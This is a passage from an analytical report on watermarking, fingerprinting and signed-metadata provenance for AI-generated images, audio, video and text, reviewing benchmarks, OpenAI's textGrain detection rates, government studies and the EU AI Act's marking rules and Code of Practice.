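The contradiction study used a single watermark. An October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work at the company Original Pictures Technologies, covers 39 watermark configurations (25 for images, 7 for audio and 7 for video) and 35 fingerprinting methods, tested against registries of up to 98,985 images. It includes only openly available models, so it does not cover Google's SynthID. The watermark tests used routine processing such as compression, resizing and cropping, not deliberate attacks.

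Pixel Seal had the best balance of quality and robustness for images and video, and AudioSeal did for audio. The most worrying result was that the standard detector for TrustMark, a family of open image watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant.

The cause is error correction, which lets TrustMark's detector recover a number after compression has damaged a few bits. The detector also reads random strings from unmarked pictures, and some are close enough to a legitimate number for the software to "correct" them into one. The researchers recommend testing for the specific number that the verifier expects. This works well for a newspaper looking for copies of its own photograph. It helps less with a browser, which has no expected number to test for when it loads an unfamiliar picture, although it could at least check whether anyone has registered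 the number it reads.

Fingerprints missed many altered copies. The best method recognised 75.5% of transformed images when the threshold was set to allow only one false match in ten million comparisons. Its developers had trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use, so a company may not be able to deploy it. The best method with a permissive licence recognised 65.0%. Most of the false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue that even a person might struggle to tell apart.

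The team then tried fingerprints and watermarks on the same damaged files. At least one of the two methods linked 69% of the image copies to their origin. Fingerprints did better on audio, and watermarks did better on video.

Watermarks and fingerprints can also interfere with each other. ISCC, an international standard, is the only open fingerprint on C2PA's list of soft-binding algorithms that covers several kinds of media. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC code of 62.0% of images so much that they no longer matched the originals. A newsroom that registered its fingerprints first and added watermarks afterwards could be unable to match most of its pictures to those fingerprints. Some watermark bits also changed between two common kinds of processor, because the software converted colours slightly differently on each.

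### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Combining the methods ought to help if each fails in different circumstances. Young and colleagues worked out how much, in the Microsoft assessment dated January 2026 and released more widely in February. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and the assessment favours C2PA's approach.

The team reasoned through possible cases and did not test a sample of files. It imagined a picture made and signed in a secure online service, with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint that all pointed to the same stored record. It then listed what a checking tool might find after various attacks and errors. The manifest could be intact, mismatched or missing, and the watermark and fingerprint could each give one of five results. The team identified 60 combinations that could occur.

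Twenty of these gave high confidence, and all of them fall into two situations. In the first, the manifest is still attached, its signature is valid and its hash matches the file. In the second, the manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. Both depend on the cryptographic hash, because only an exact match can show that the file hasn't changed since signing. Watermarks and fingerprints are designed to tolerate changes, so neither can show this alone.

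Some combinations are far more common than others, so the 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable provenance until C2PA spreads. The result also follows partly from the definition of high confidence, which requires a validated C2PA manifest. A good watermark might be enough for someone who only wanted to know whether a picture came from a particular AI generator.

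The second situation also covers fewer cases than it seems to. If a platform removed the manifest and shrank the picture, as in the flooded-street example, the result drops to low confidence even though nobody has changed what the picture shows.

A camera's signing key is harder to protect than one that an online service keeps on a guarded server, because the camera's owner can take the device apart. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence unless it protects the key inside secure hardware.

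"Reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real, are a particular concern. Someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial edit to an authentic photograph, so that the tool's accurate mark discredits the whole picture. A detector that reports only "AI" would help the attacker, but one that shows the original and highlights the edited area would let readers see that the change was minor.

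Partly for this reason, the team suggests that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that forensic investigators get access to the rest. This would reduce confusion, but it could also hide useful evidence. AFP helped expose the fake Maduro photograph by finding SynthID in a cropped copy, which would be a low-confidence result on Microsoft's scale. If only specialists had been able to see such results, ordinary users would have found it harder to check the picture themselves. The assessment also allows tools to show weak evidence if they label it clearly, which seems better than hiding it.

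### OpenAI's text watermark

Microsoft's team largely left out text because it considered text provenance less mature. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, in response to the EU's marking duty. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with "significant limitations", and the company's test results support this.

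Like the schemes described earlier, textGrain uses a secret key to influence which words a model picks. Its first author, Xiang Li, gave an example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily. If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance stays at 50%, but someone with the right key can detect the bias. The software limits how much randomness the key may use up, so the model can still give varied answers to the same prompt.

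OpenAI set its watermark detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages on the same subject (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less freedom to choose its words.

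Editing did more damage. 樊 reports that, in a test on 400-token passages, the detector found 92% of unedited passages, 66% of those with 10% of their words replaced by synonyms, and 17% of those with 25% replaced. So the mark can catch people who copy and paste, but it will usually miss a student who replaces one word in four. These figures may not hold for other languages. Li said that developers would have to retune the settings for Chinese.

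There is a theoretical reason to expect some of this weakness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied how much of a watermark must survive editing before any detector can find it. In a text of *n* tokens, let the share that still carries the mark be about *n*^−*p*, and let the model's uncertainty about each token (the probability that it picks something other than its favourite) be about *n*^−*q*. Larger values of *p* and *q* therefore mean heavier editing and more predictable text. In the basic version of textGrain, detection is possible only when

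p + q < 1/2

For Gumbel-max, an older scheme in which the key fully determines each word, the condition is

2p + q < 1

In a text of 10,000 tokens with an uncertainty of 10% per token, *q* equals 1/4. A textGrain mark then requires *p* below 1/4, so more than about 10% of the tokens must still carry it. Gumbel-max requires *p* below 3/8, which lowers that threshold to about 3%. These limits are for very long texts and ignore constant factors, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that OpenAI gave up some resistance to editing.

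It seems possible to keep output varied without this loss of detectability. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in cases where textGrain does not. They also propose a detector that makes better use of the existing marks.

Other companies have reported stronger results. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that the French AI company's watermark had detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target rate. The companies tested different models, so their results are not directly comparable. A high detection rate on a model's original output also does not show how well a mark survives rewording.

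### How often a positive result is right

The share of positive results that are correct depends on how many of the passages carry the mark, as well as on the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 99% of positive results are correct.

Suppose someone checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and 10% of them carry OpenAI's watermark. The detector flags about 800 of the 1,000 watermarked passages and wrongly flags 90, or 1%, of the 9,000 others. About 90% of the roughly 890 flagged passages therefore carry the watermark.

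Now suppose that only 1% carry the mark. The detector finds 80 of the 100 marked passages and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 others. Only 80 of 179 positives are right, or about 45%, so a flagged writer is more likely than not to be innocent. In general, if a share *m* of passages is marked, the detector finds a fraction *d* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, the share of positives that is correct is

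md / (md + (1 − m)f)

The table applies this formula to four cases. The Mistral row uses 93%, the middle of its reported range.

| Case | Detection rate | False positive rate | Positives that are right if 10% are marked | Positives that are right if 1% are marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| OpenAI, 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% |
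| OpenAI, 400 tokens, a quarter of words replaced | 17% | 1% | 65% | 15% |
| Mistral | 93% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

When marked text is rare, testing longer passages barely makes a positive result more reliable, because the false positives come from the much larger group of unmarked texts. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that even a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough for education or spam filtering.

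A teacher can learn little from a negative result on edited text. When writers have replaced a quarter of the words, the detector misses 83% of marked passages. If 10% of all passages are marked, a negative result lowers the chance that a passage is marked only to about 8.5%.

Even a correct positive does not mean that AI wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", because people often use Claude to proofread or translate their own work. Li made the same point about textGrain. A writer who asks for help with two sentences but pastes back the whole passage may get a watermark on all of it.

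### What a rule can ask for

The EU's AI Act requires marks to be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor C2PA sets a performance threshold. Without one, the same mark can pass or fail depending on the test. OpenAI's watermark performs well on unedited 400-token psychology passages but poorly after someone has changed a quarter of the words. A regulator would have to specify the length, subject and language of the passages, and the amount of editing, before a detection rate meant much.

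If "robust" means finding damaged marks and "reliable" means rarely accusing unmarked content, the two also conflict, because a more tolerant detector improves the first and worsens the second, as TrustMark's did. For text, the trade-off can be estimated roughly by assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that finds 80% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate would then find only about 53% at a 0.1% rate. But if 1% of passages are marked, about 84% of the passages it flags would be marked, up from 45%. The lower false positive rate is a good trade for accusations against individuals, but may not be for estimating how much AI text is circulating online.

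Making marks robust against a determined attacker is much harder. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that regeneration attacks can remove invisible watermarks from pixels, and Young and colleagues criticise laws that require marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard they consider infeasible. A more realistic rule would require marks to survive what platforms and ordinary users routinely do to files, and require companies to publish false positive rates alongside detection rates.

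Marks are even harder to make robust when the public can use the detectors. Li warned that anyone with unlimited access could keep rewording a passage until the mark disappeared, so limits on repeated checks may be necessary.

A duty on the company that adds a mark covers only part of the system. Nikon revoked its compromised certificate, but the faked photograph still passed in Adobe's tool months later. Preventing that would take a requirement on the makers of validators.

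## How have governments compared the methods?

Since 2021, several governments have written or commissioned reviews to find out which methods work. The reviewers mostly agree that no single method is good enough and that producers should combine several. Their evidence on how well each method works is weaker, because most of them summarised other people's research and ran few or no tests.

### From a proposed task force to NIST

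The American effort began with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended a federal task force on technology for certifying where media come from. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose team had already built a prototype, was one of the 15 commissioners. That July, Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Deepfake Task Force Act. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have had the Department of Homeland Security lead officials, academics and companies in studying whether provenance standards could work.

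President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to report on ways of authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content. The department's standards institute, NIST, produced *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview based on existing research, public comments and consultations. The report divides the methods into those that record provenance (watermarks and metadata) and those that detect synthetic content, but does not rank them.

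NIST concluded that no technique was a complete solution and that each one's usefulness depended on who used it and for what. Recorded provenance might suit the general public, while forensic detectors might be better left to analysts at platforms or specialist organisations. For high-stakes uses such as election security, NIST suggested several layers of defence. It warned that a valid provenance record can create false confidence, for instance when someone posts a genuine photograph out of context.

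NIST wrote that the efficacy of many of the approaches had not been fully examined, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. Google's Pixel 10, which signs its photographs, went on sale nine months later, but one model does not amount to widespread use.

NIST considered separately how to test marks, the tools that read them, forensic detectors and human judges. This division is useful because a mark can be sound even when the tool that reads it is not. The Nikon case, in which Adobe's tool accepted a signature made with a compromised key, was a failure of this kind. But NIST set no passing scores for the tests, and most of the measures it discussed apply when someone makes or views content. It offered less for the stage in between, when platforms publish files and often strip their metadata.

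President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months after NIST finished its report, but Fritz still used the report later as a model for classifying watermarks in the European Commission's image and video study. The federal government has since focused more on forensics. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested turning a NIST programme that evaluates deepfake detectors into a voluntary benchmark, mainly to help courts deal with fake evidence. That could improve forensic detectors, but it would not help a regulator choose between a watermark and a signed manifest.

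### An endorsement by security agencies, and Ofcom's tests

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada and Britain published guidance on Content Credentials. They covered only this system and referred readers to NIST for a wider comparison, so the guidance is more an endorsement than a review. The agencies urged early and widespread adoption, preferably of Durable Content Credentials, which back up the signed manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint.

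The four cybersecurity agencies acknowledged some limits, including that text was the least tested medium and that people might become suspicious of unsigned media. More surprisingly for cybersecurity agencies, they left the technical details of secure implementation out of scope while telling organisations to start preparing.

Many of the failures that Golaszewski and colleagues later found were in implementation. They advised against relying on C2PA yet for uses such as journalism, which suggests that the 2025 endorsement was premature.

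Ofcom, the British communications regulator, compared a broader range of methods in *The Attribution Toolkit*, a discussion paper of July 2025. It covered watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context annotations, which are notes that give viewers background on a post. In technical tests, Ofcom found that basic edits could often remove watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues reported in 2026 that the best open watermarks survived most routine processing, so the choice of watermark matters.

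Ofcom also studied users and concluded that these measures can help people think more critically about what they see, but that platforms should not leave it to individuals to spot deepfakes. It wanted labels to explain how someone had used AI as well as whether they had, a detail that would have helped Congressman Khanna with his football photo.

### The European Commission's three studies

The most detailed official comparison is the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), published on 8 May. The Commission paid outside academics to write the studies as a technical evidence base for the EU Code. Fritz covered images and video, Puccetti (2026) covered text in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, and Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) covered sound in *Technical Solutions for Marking and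 Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*.

The studies were public for only 33 days before the Code appeared, but the Commission had them for longer. Fritz finished in October 2025 and Puccetti in January 2026, and Serra and colleagues had presented a draft at a Commission workshop in September 2025.

All three studies start from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act does not define these four words, so each study supplies its own definitions.

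### Images and video

Fritz, of the German research centre CISPA, gives verdicts in prose, without scores or weights. The table condenses them.

| Method | Effectiveness | Interoperability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | High if producers adopt it widely, though signers can lie | Good in principle, but vendors' own lists of accepted signers could fragment it | Very hard to forge, easy to remove | The highest, provided keys stay safe |
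| Plain metadata | Works only where people are honest | Potentially high, if everyone uses the same field | Very poor | Depends on who wrote the label |
| Watermark | High where generators add one | Poor, because companies use different detectors | Moderate: survives simple edits but not all attacks | Usually good, with some risk of error |
| Forensic detection | Often 80–99% accurate in controlled tests, worse on new generators | Hardly applies, since there is no mark to share | Weak: slight changes can fool it | Varies widely |

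Fritz recommends that AI companies add both a signed manifest and a watermark wherever feasible, and that platforms check for both. Forensic detection would then be a fallback for content with no mark.

The study is hard on C2PA, even though signed metadata does well in it. Fritz objects that:

- C2PA does not check whether the signed statements are true;
- the specification is complicated, with several overlapping data formats, and C2PA developed it largely behind closed doors;
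- certificates can be expensive, and Adobe's list of accepted ones gives a single vendor too much influence;
- the rules allow expired or revoked certificates;
- checking a manifest stored apart from its file can reveal to a company who is looking at what;
- manifests take up a lot of space.

On several of these points, including size and independence from vendors, Fritz prefers SEAL.

The main weakness of this critique is its source. The only analysis Fritz cites for the list is a comparison on SEAL's project page, written by SEAL's developer, Neal Krawetz. The developer of a rival to C2PA may well know where C2PA is weak, but has little reason to look equally hard for its strengths. Fritz also cites version 1.4 of the C2PA specification, although version 2.2 was available before the study was finished.

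Some of the objections are valid anyway. Nikon's revoked certificate showed that the revocation problem was real. Krawetz was among the researchers who reported that case too, but anyone could repeat the check on Adobe's public tool. Other objections are weaker. C2PA now has its own trust list, which partly answers the complaint about Adobe. The privacy problem concerns manifests stored separately, and the NSA and its partners note that Content Credentials can work offline. SEAL itself needs an internet lookup to fetch a key, and that lookup reveals the signer's domain but not the picture.

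The objection about false statements does not favour SEAL at all, because SEAL does not check them either, as Serra and colleagues point out.

Fritz is not always consistent about C2PA either. Fritz criticizes the storage that manifests need in one chapter, but says in another that they add little to file size. Fritz also calls the specification "open and royalty-free" but later recommends C2PA "or preferably an open standard".

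Fritz nevertheless calls C2PA the most concrete standard available. C2PA has published detailed rules for embedding, signing and checking records in common file formats, and companies such as Adobe have built them into products. Watermarking has no common standard. The governance and key management of JPEG Trust, an international framework for media authenticity, still seemed to be in development, and Fritz found no recent evaluations that included it. The study's chapter on standards does not mention SEAL. Fritz's position makes sense if SEAL is the neater design for proving who signed a file but only C2PA has enough rules and users for a regulator to cite it in a code.

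Fritz also sets out how someone could test watermarks properly. Testers would compress each picture at two levels, blur it, resize it and crop it to its central 80%, measuring detection and false positive rates after each change. They would also check how much the watermark had altered the picture. One measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for ordinary 8-bit images is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

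where MSE is the average squared difference between the original and marked pixels. Fritz suggests a minimum of about 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The study gives no comparable minimum for detection, however, and Fritz did not run the tests.

### Text

Puccetti, of Italy's National Research Council, is more systematic and rates five methods in the text study. The image study or earlier sections have already covered four of them: watermarks, metadata, logs and forensic detectors. The fifth, structural marking, changes the model's weights so that its output carries a mark, much as Stable Signature does for images.

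Puccetti rates each method on eight properties, using five-step verbal scales. The table turns the steps into numbers, with 5 as the best.

| Property | Watermark | Structural mark | Signed metadata | Log | Forensic detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling AI text from human text | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Working on short texts | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Strength of supporting evidence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
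| Surviving edits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Working across subjects and styles | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Resisting imitation | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Accessibility to users | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interoperability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Puccetti does not weight the properties or add up the ratings, and stresses that they are a personal assessment without peer review. Adding them up shows how much the weights matter. With equal weights, signed metadata scores highest, with 33 points out of 40, even though copying and pasting a passage into an email usually removes its metadata. Logs (29), watermarks (28), forensic detectors (26) and structural marks (23) follow.

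Suppose instead that surviving edits gets a weight of *w*, while each of the other seven properties keeps a weight of 1. The totals for the top three are then:

- signed metadata: 32 + *w*
- logs: 25 + 4*w*
- watermarks: 25 + 3*w*

Logs outscore metadata once *w* exceeds 7/3, and watermarks outscore it once *w* exceeds 3.5. A regulator worried about text circulating on social media might easily give edits that much weight, while a hospital archiving its own documents would not. The steps on the scales are not equal in size, so these totals are only a rough guide, but they show that the best method depends on what it is for.

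Puccetti therefore recommends different methods for different uses, which is more useful to a policymaker than an overall ranking would be. General chatbots could use metadata and watermarks together, with logs and forensic detectors as possible additions. AI-written medical reports could carry signed metadata inside the document, and open-weight models could use structural marks despite their weaker performance.

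Combining watermarks with signed manifests does not prevent every attack. Someone could edit a chatbot's harmless answer into an offensive one without destroying its watermark, which would make the chatbot's company look responsible. A signed manifest would expose the change, but the attacker can delete the manifest and leave the watermark in place.

The study includes a small experiment, which Puccetti presents only as an illustration. It tested six watermarking schemes on two fairly small, older language models, with a false positive rate of 1%. The detectors found 96–100% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 83–96% at 50 tokens. When Puccetti replaced half the words with synonyms, they found between 48% and 99.5%, depending on the scheme and the model, so a single rating for "watermarks" leaves out most of the variation.

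These results look optimistic beside those for OpenAI's textGrain, which was announced nine months after Puccetti finished. The study's illustrative numerical scale gives the lowest grade, 1, to a method that detects 80% or less of marked 200-token texts, and textGrain was on that borderline with psychology passages. A method also gets a 1 for surviving edits if its detection rate falls below 80% when fewer than a tenth of the words change. Even in longer passages, textGrain's rate fell well below 80% when a tenth of the words changed, so it would probably get a 1 where Puccetti gave watermarks a 3.

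The comparison isn't exact, because the models and passages differed. Small, older models may write less predictably, which leaves more room to hide a watermark. That possibility is a reason to test watermarks on the commercial systems the law covers before drawing conclusions from academic models.

Puccetti is more persuasive on the value of testing in general. Some researchers had proved, under assumptions that seemed reasonable, that an attacker could remove any text watermark without spoiling the text. Others later tried the attack and found that watermarks could resist it in practice. The study's scale for supporting evidence therefore ranks experiments above theory. Its top grade is reserved for methods deployed to large numbers of real users, and no method received it.

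### Audio

Serra and colleagues, at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and Aalto University in Finland, combined a literature review with more than a dozen interviews and a public questionnaire. They used 13 criteria, including cost, sound quality and disruption to existing production, but like Fritz, they gave no scores.

They treat C2PA and SEAL more evenly than Fritz does. A SEAL record is usually under 500 bytes, while a complex C2PA record can exceed a megabyte. This is partly because a C2PA record can include a history of edits and the AI tools involved, which a SEAL signature does not. Whether SEAL's smaller size is an advantage depends on whether anyone needs that history.

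Published experiments show that audio watermarks differ in how well they survive common changes to a recording. The share of wrongly read bits rose from about 3% to 14% for Audiowmark, a traditional system, under such changes. WavMark, which uses neural networks, had an error rate of about 0.5% in similar conditions. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again can damage every type of audio watermark available at the time. This is easy to do, and people do it without meaning to harm the watermark whenever they film a screen.

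Forensic detectors of AI music did much worse outside the laboratory. One approach reached more than 99% accuracy under controlled conditions, but some accuracy scores fell almost to zero after a pitch change and below 20% after added noise. Detectors trained on one type of audio generator sometimes failed completely on another.

On this evidence, Serra and colleagues conclude that signed metadata is ready to use now and that watermarks first need common standards and certification. They regard forensic detection as a research tool that companies should not yet use to comply with the law, whereas Fritz calls it an "indispensable safety net". They disagree partly because Fritz is thinking of regulators trying to find people who deliberately leave content unmarked. But a detector that fails when someone changes the pitch would not catch many of those people.

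The audio team also suggests fingerprinting authentic recordings instead of AI-generated ones. A parliament could fingerprint the official recordings of its debates and treat a supposed clip of a debate as suspect if it matches none of them. The archive would be far smaller than a registry of everything that AI systems generate. But a missing match would not prove forgery, because the archive might be incomplete or the search might fail.

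### Where the studies pull apart

The three studies disagree most about logging AI output. Puccetti rates it best of the five methods at surviving edits, while Fritz doubts that it can work for images and video. Serra and colleagues report that the experts they consulted were divided. Music recognition services already search collections of up to a billion songs, but AI systems may produce hundreds of billions of recordings.

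Fritz argues that an AI-generated picture can be almost identical to a real one, so a fingerprint would need nearly as much detail as the picture itself to tell the two apart. A compact fingerprint that could separate all AI pictures from real ones would amount to a perfect forensic detector, which nobody has.

This argument seems to set too high a standard for a log. A log only has to match copies of particular items that the company made, without identifying what AI pictures have in common. The fingerprints in the previous section matched copies, though imperfectly. Fritz's argument is stronger where AI has only slightly altered a real photograph, since a fingerprint may then match the original as well. Fritz also acknowledges that others dispute the argument.

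The studies also use the same legal terms differently. Puccetti uses "reliability" for whether a method works across subjects and whether outsiders can imitate the mark. Serra and colleagues use it for consistent performance over time and in different settings, and Fritz mostly for error rates and the security of keys. The meaning of "accessibility" varies even more. Puccetti uses it in the sense of EU rules on access for people with disabilities, while Serra and colleagues use it for how easily companies and creators can adopt a method. A regulator therefore cannot compare the three sets of verdicts to conclude that, say, audio watermarks are more reliable than text watermarks.

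Even Puccetti's ratings for disabled users are based on whether someone could build a suitable interface, not on trials of one. Puccetti suggests warning people about AI text with something like a cookie banner, but participants at a workshop on the study objected that such banners can be difficult for people with some disabilities.

Opinions also differ on whether the law should prohibit removing marks. Serra and colleagues want it to, much as EU copyright law protects technical locks on music and films. Participants in Fritz's consultation worried that modern compression software could then break the law by accidentally removing marks. The audio team also acknowledges that removal can be accidental, so a ban limited to deliberate removal might satisfy both sides, although intent would be hard to prove.

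### How much weight the reviews can bear

None of these reviews applied a common test to all the methods. Fritz notes that watermark researchers have no unified benchmark and little experience of real attacks. Puccetti's experiment covered watermarks but not the other four methods. The audio team had to compare figures from separate papers, each with its own recordings and attacks.

The developers of the methods often wrote those papers themselves. WavMark's developers ran the comparison in which it beat Audiowmark, and AudioSeal's developers ran the one in which AudioSeal beat WavMark. The results may be correct, but developers can choose attacks they have trained their own system to survive. Serra and colleagues at least chose open-source watermarks as their main examples, so that others can check the claims.

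Outsiders had less information about SynthID, and Fritz writes that there was too little to assess how it worked on images and video. The study nevertheless repeats Google's claims that the watermark survives cropping and resizing, uses it as an example of good design and names it among the technologies that companies could adopt. A review for a regulator should have separated Google's claims from independent findings. SynthID has since helped fact-checkers, including with the false Maduro photograph, but such successes do not show how often it fails to detect a watermark.

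The Commission's experts recognised the need for better evidence. Fritz proposed that the EU regularly sample online content to see how much of it carries working marks, and invite security researchers to try to remove them. Serra and colleagues wanted public benchmarks and a certification scheme with measurable thresholds, under which companies would have to recertify as technology changed. They also proposed joint trials by regulators, platforms and researchers before systems are widely deployed. The large benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues supplied some of this evidence for open watermarks and fingerprints, but it came from a private company in October 2026, four months after the EU published its Code.

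## What do the laws require?

The EU, South Korea, India, California and China have all passed rules on marking or labelling AI-generated media. They differ most in how closely they specify the technique. The EU's AI Act sets goals and leaves the method to a voluntary code. California lists the information a mark must include and relies on outside standards bodies for parts of the technique, while the Chinese government wrote the format itself.

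### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's marking duty falls on providers, the companies that put a generative AI system on the market under their own name. Article 50(2) requires them to give the system's output a machine-readable mark that identifies it as AI-generated or manipulated. The article does not mention watermarks or manifests, but it requires providers' methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

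The AI Act's marking requirement exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The Commission's final guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, also exclude AI translations, source code, short outputs and data that machines send only to each other, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. A company can also leave output unmarked if it is meant to stay inside the organisation, in a controlled environment with safeguards against misuse. The exclusion for translations may be a problem because translating a chatbot's answer can destroy its watermark, and the translation tool would not have to add a new one.

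Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, meaning those who use AI systems in their work, to label deepfakes visibly. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines give "deepfake" a broad meaning. According to Reed Smith, it can include a realistic portrait of an invented person or an advert in which AI makes a product look better than it is.

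Deployers can use free EU icons built around the letters "AI". In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

Even so, Article 50 would have required a mark in the file of Ian Weber's false photograph of Maduro, but probably no label that readers could see. Google would have had to add the mark, which it did anyway. The duty to label is aimed at professional use, and Weber seems to have posted the photograph as a private individual. X would not count as a deployer just for distributing other people's pictures, and the parties and news sites that shared the photograph had not used AI to make it.

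### What the EU Code asks for

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, gives each of the four requirements a single meaning, which the Commission's three studies had not done. Effectiveness means that people can access and understand the detector's results. Reliability means accuracy on unaltered content, including how that accuracy varies with length and subject. Robustness means accuracy after ordinary processing or a deliberate attack. Interoperability means that detection works across different companies' systems.

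Signatories must add both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, sound, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. The metadata only has to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code encourages, but does not require, signatories to add the names of the system and the company. The metadata must follow an established standard, but these measures do not name one. This neutral wording still steers most companies towards C2PA, which Fritz found to be the most concrete standard available.

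Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer on a web page, cannot carry metadata, so signatories need only watermark it. They must do so for texts of more than 200 tokens, the length at which the drafters thought current techniques reached "a basic level of reliability". For example, OpenAI's detector found about 80% of marked psychology passages of that length.

A single mark is also enough for a product that generates media in a closed setting, mainly for instruction, if technical measures keep the output inside that setting. Signatories may add fingerprinting or logging, but cannot rely on either alone.

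Signatories must also provide a free detector for their own marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if the detector is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get unlimited free access. For text watermarks, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead the public.

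Each result has to show, where possible, whether it came from metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can also ask for a signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the file they submitted. Signed copies would have helped The Intercept prove that Gemini gave it contradictory answers about the same White House photo.

The Code is much vaguer about how well the marks must work. It lists the ordinary changes they should withstand, including screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, replacing words with synonyms, and translating a text back and forth. But it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Companies test their marks against their own benchmarks until the Commission's AI Office endorses common ones.

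This matters most for free-form text, which has only one mark. Under the Code, a company's marks are judged together, so a picture's signed metadata can make up for a weak watermark. For text, a national regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI's 17% detection rate after heavy synonym replacement was the best technically feasible, and the Code gives no figure to compare it with.

A signatory can replace the standard pair of marks with one or more other techniques if it proves to the authorities that they perform at least as well on all four requirements. This keeps the Code from locking in today's methods. Such proof looks hard to give in practice, because nobody has measured how well the standard pair performs on a common test and the Code doesn't specify a level to match. A company that uses the standard pair at least starts from the approach the drafters had in mind.

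### How the drafts changed

The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code in consultation with AI companies, developers of marking tools, academics and civil society groups. The experts began in November 2025 and published a first draft in December. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, called for several layers of marking but didn't specify how many. It also called for fingerprinting or logging "where necessary" to cover gaps in the other marks.

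Several of the first draft's demands did not survive as obligations:

- Metadata had to record what kind of operation the AI had performed, such as generation or editing. This is now optional.
- Companies had to offer a signed certificate for text, so that a user could prove which system had written it. The final Code has no such duty.
- Companies that supplied models to other providers had to build marking into the model. The final Code only encourages this, so a small firm that builds on someone else's model may have to find its own marking tool.

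The second draft, published in March 2026, settled on secured metadata plus a watermark and made fingerprinting and logging optional. It also dropped a scheme for classifying content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). But Freshfields reports that it required a publicly readable watermark in images, sound and video. Under the final text of 10 June, watermark detectors must be interoperable by 2 February 2027, and a publicly readable watermark is one of several ways to meet that requirement. The final text also added the 200-token threshold and the exception for closed products.

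The drafters sided with Serra and colleagues on forensic detection, which they judged too immature to satisfy the law.

Most of the changes brought the Code closer to what companies could already do. That was sensible because the first deadline was 53 days after publication, but making the type of operation optional seems a mistake. The compulsory record, like the phrase "made or edited" in Google's detector, no longer has to distinguish making from editing.

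### Why a voluntary code steers behaviour

Companies must comply with Article 50 even if they don't follow the Code. On 8 July 2026 the Commission concluded that the Code adequately covers the Article's marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, endorsed that view the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatures had been conditional on this approval. Without it, following the Code would have carried less legal weight, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

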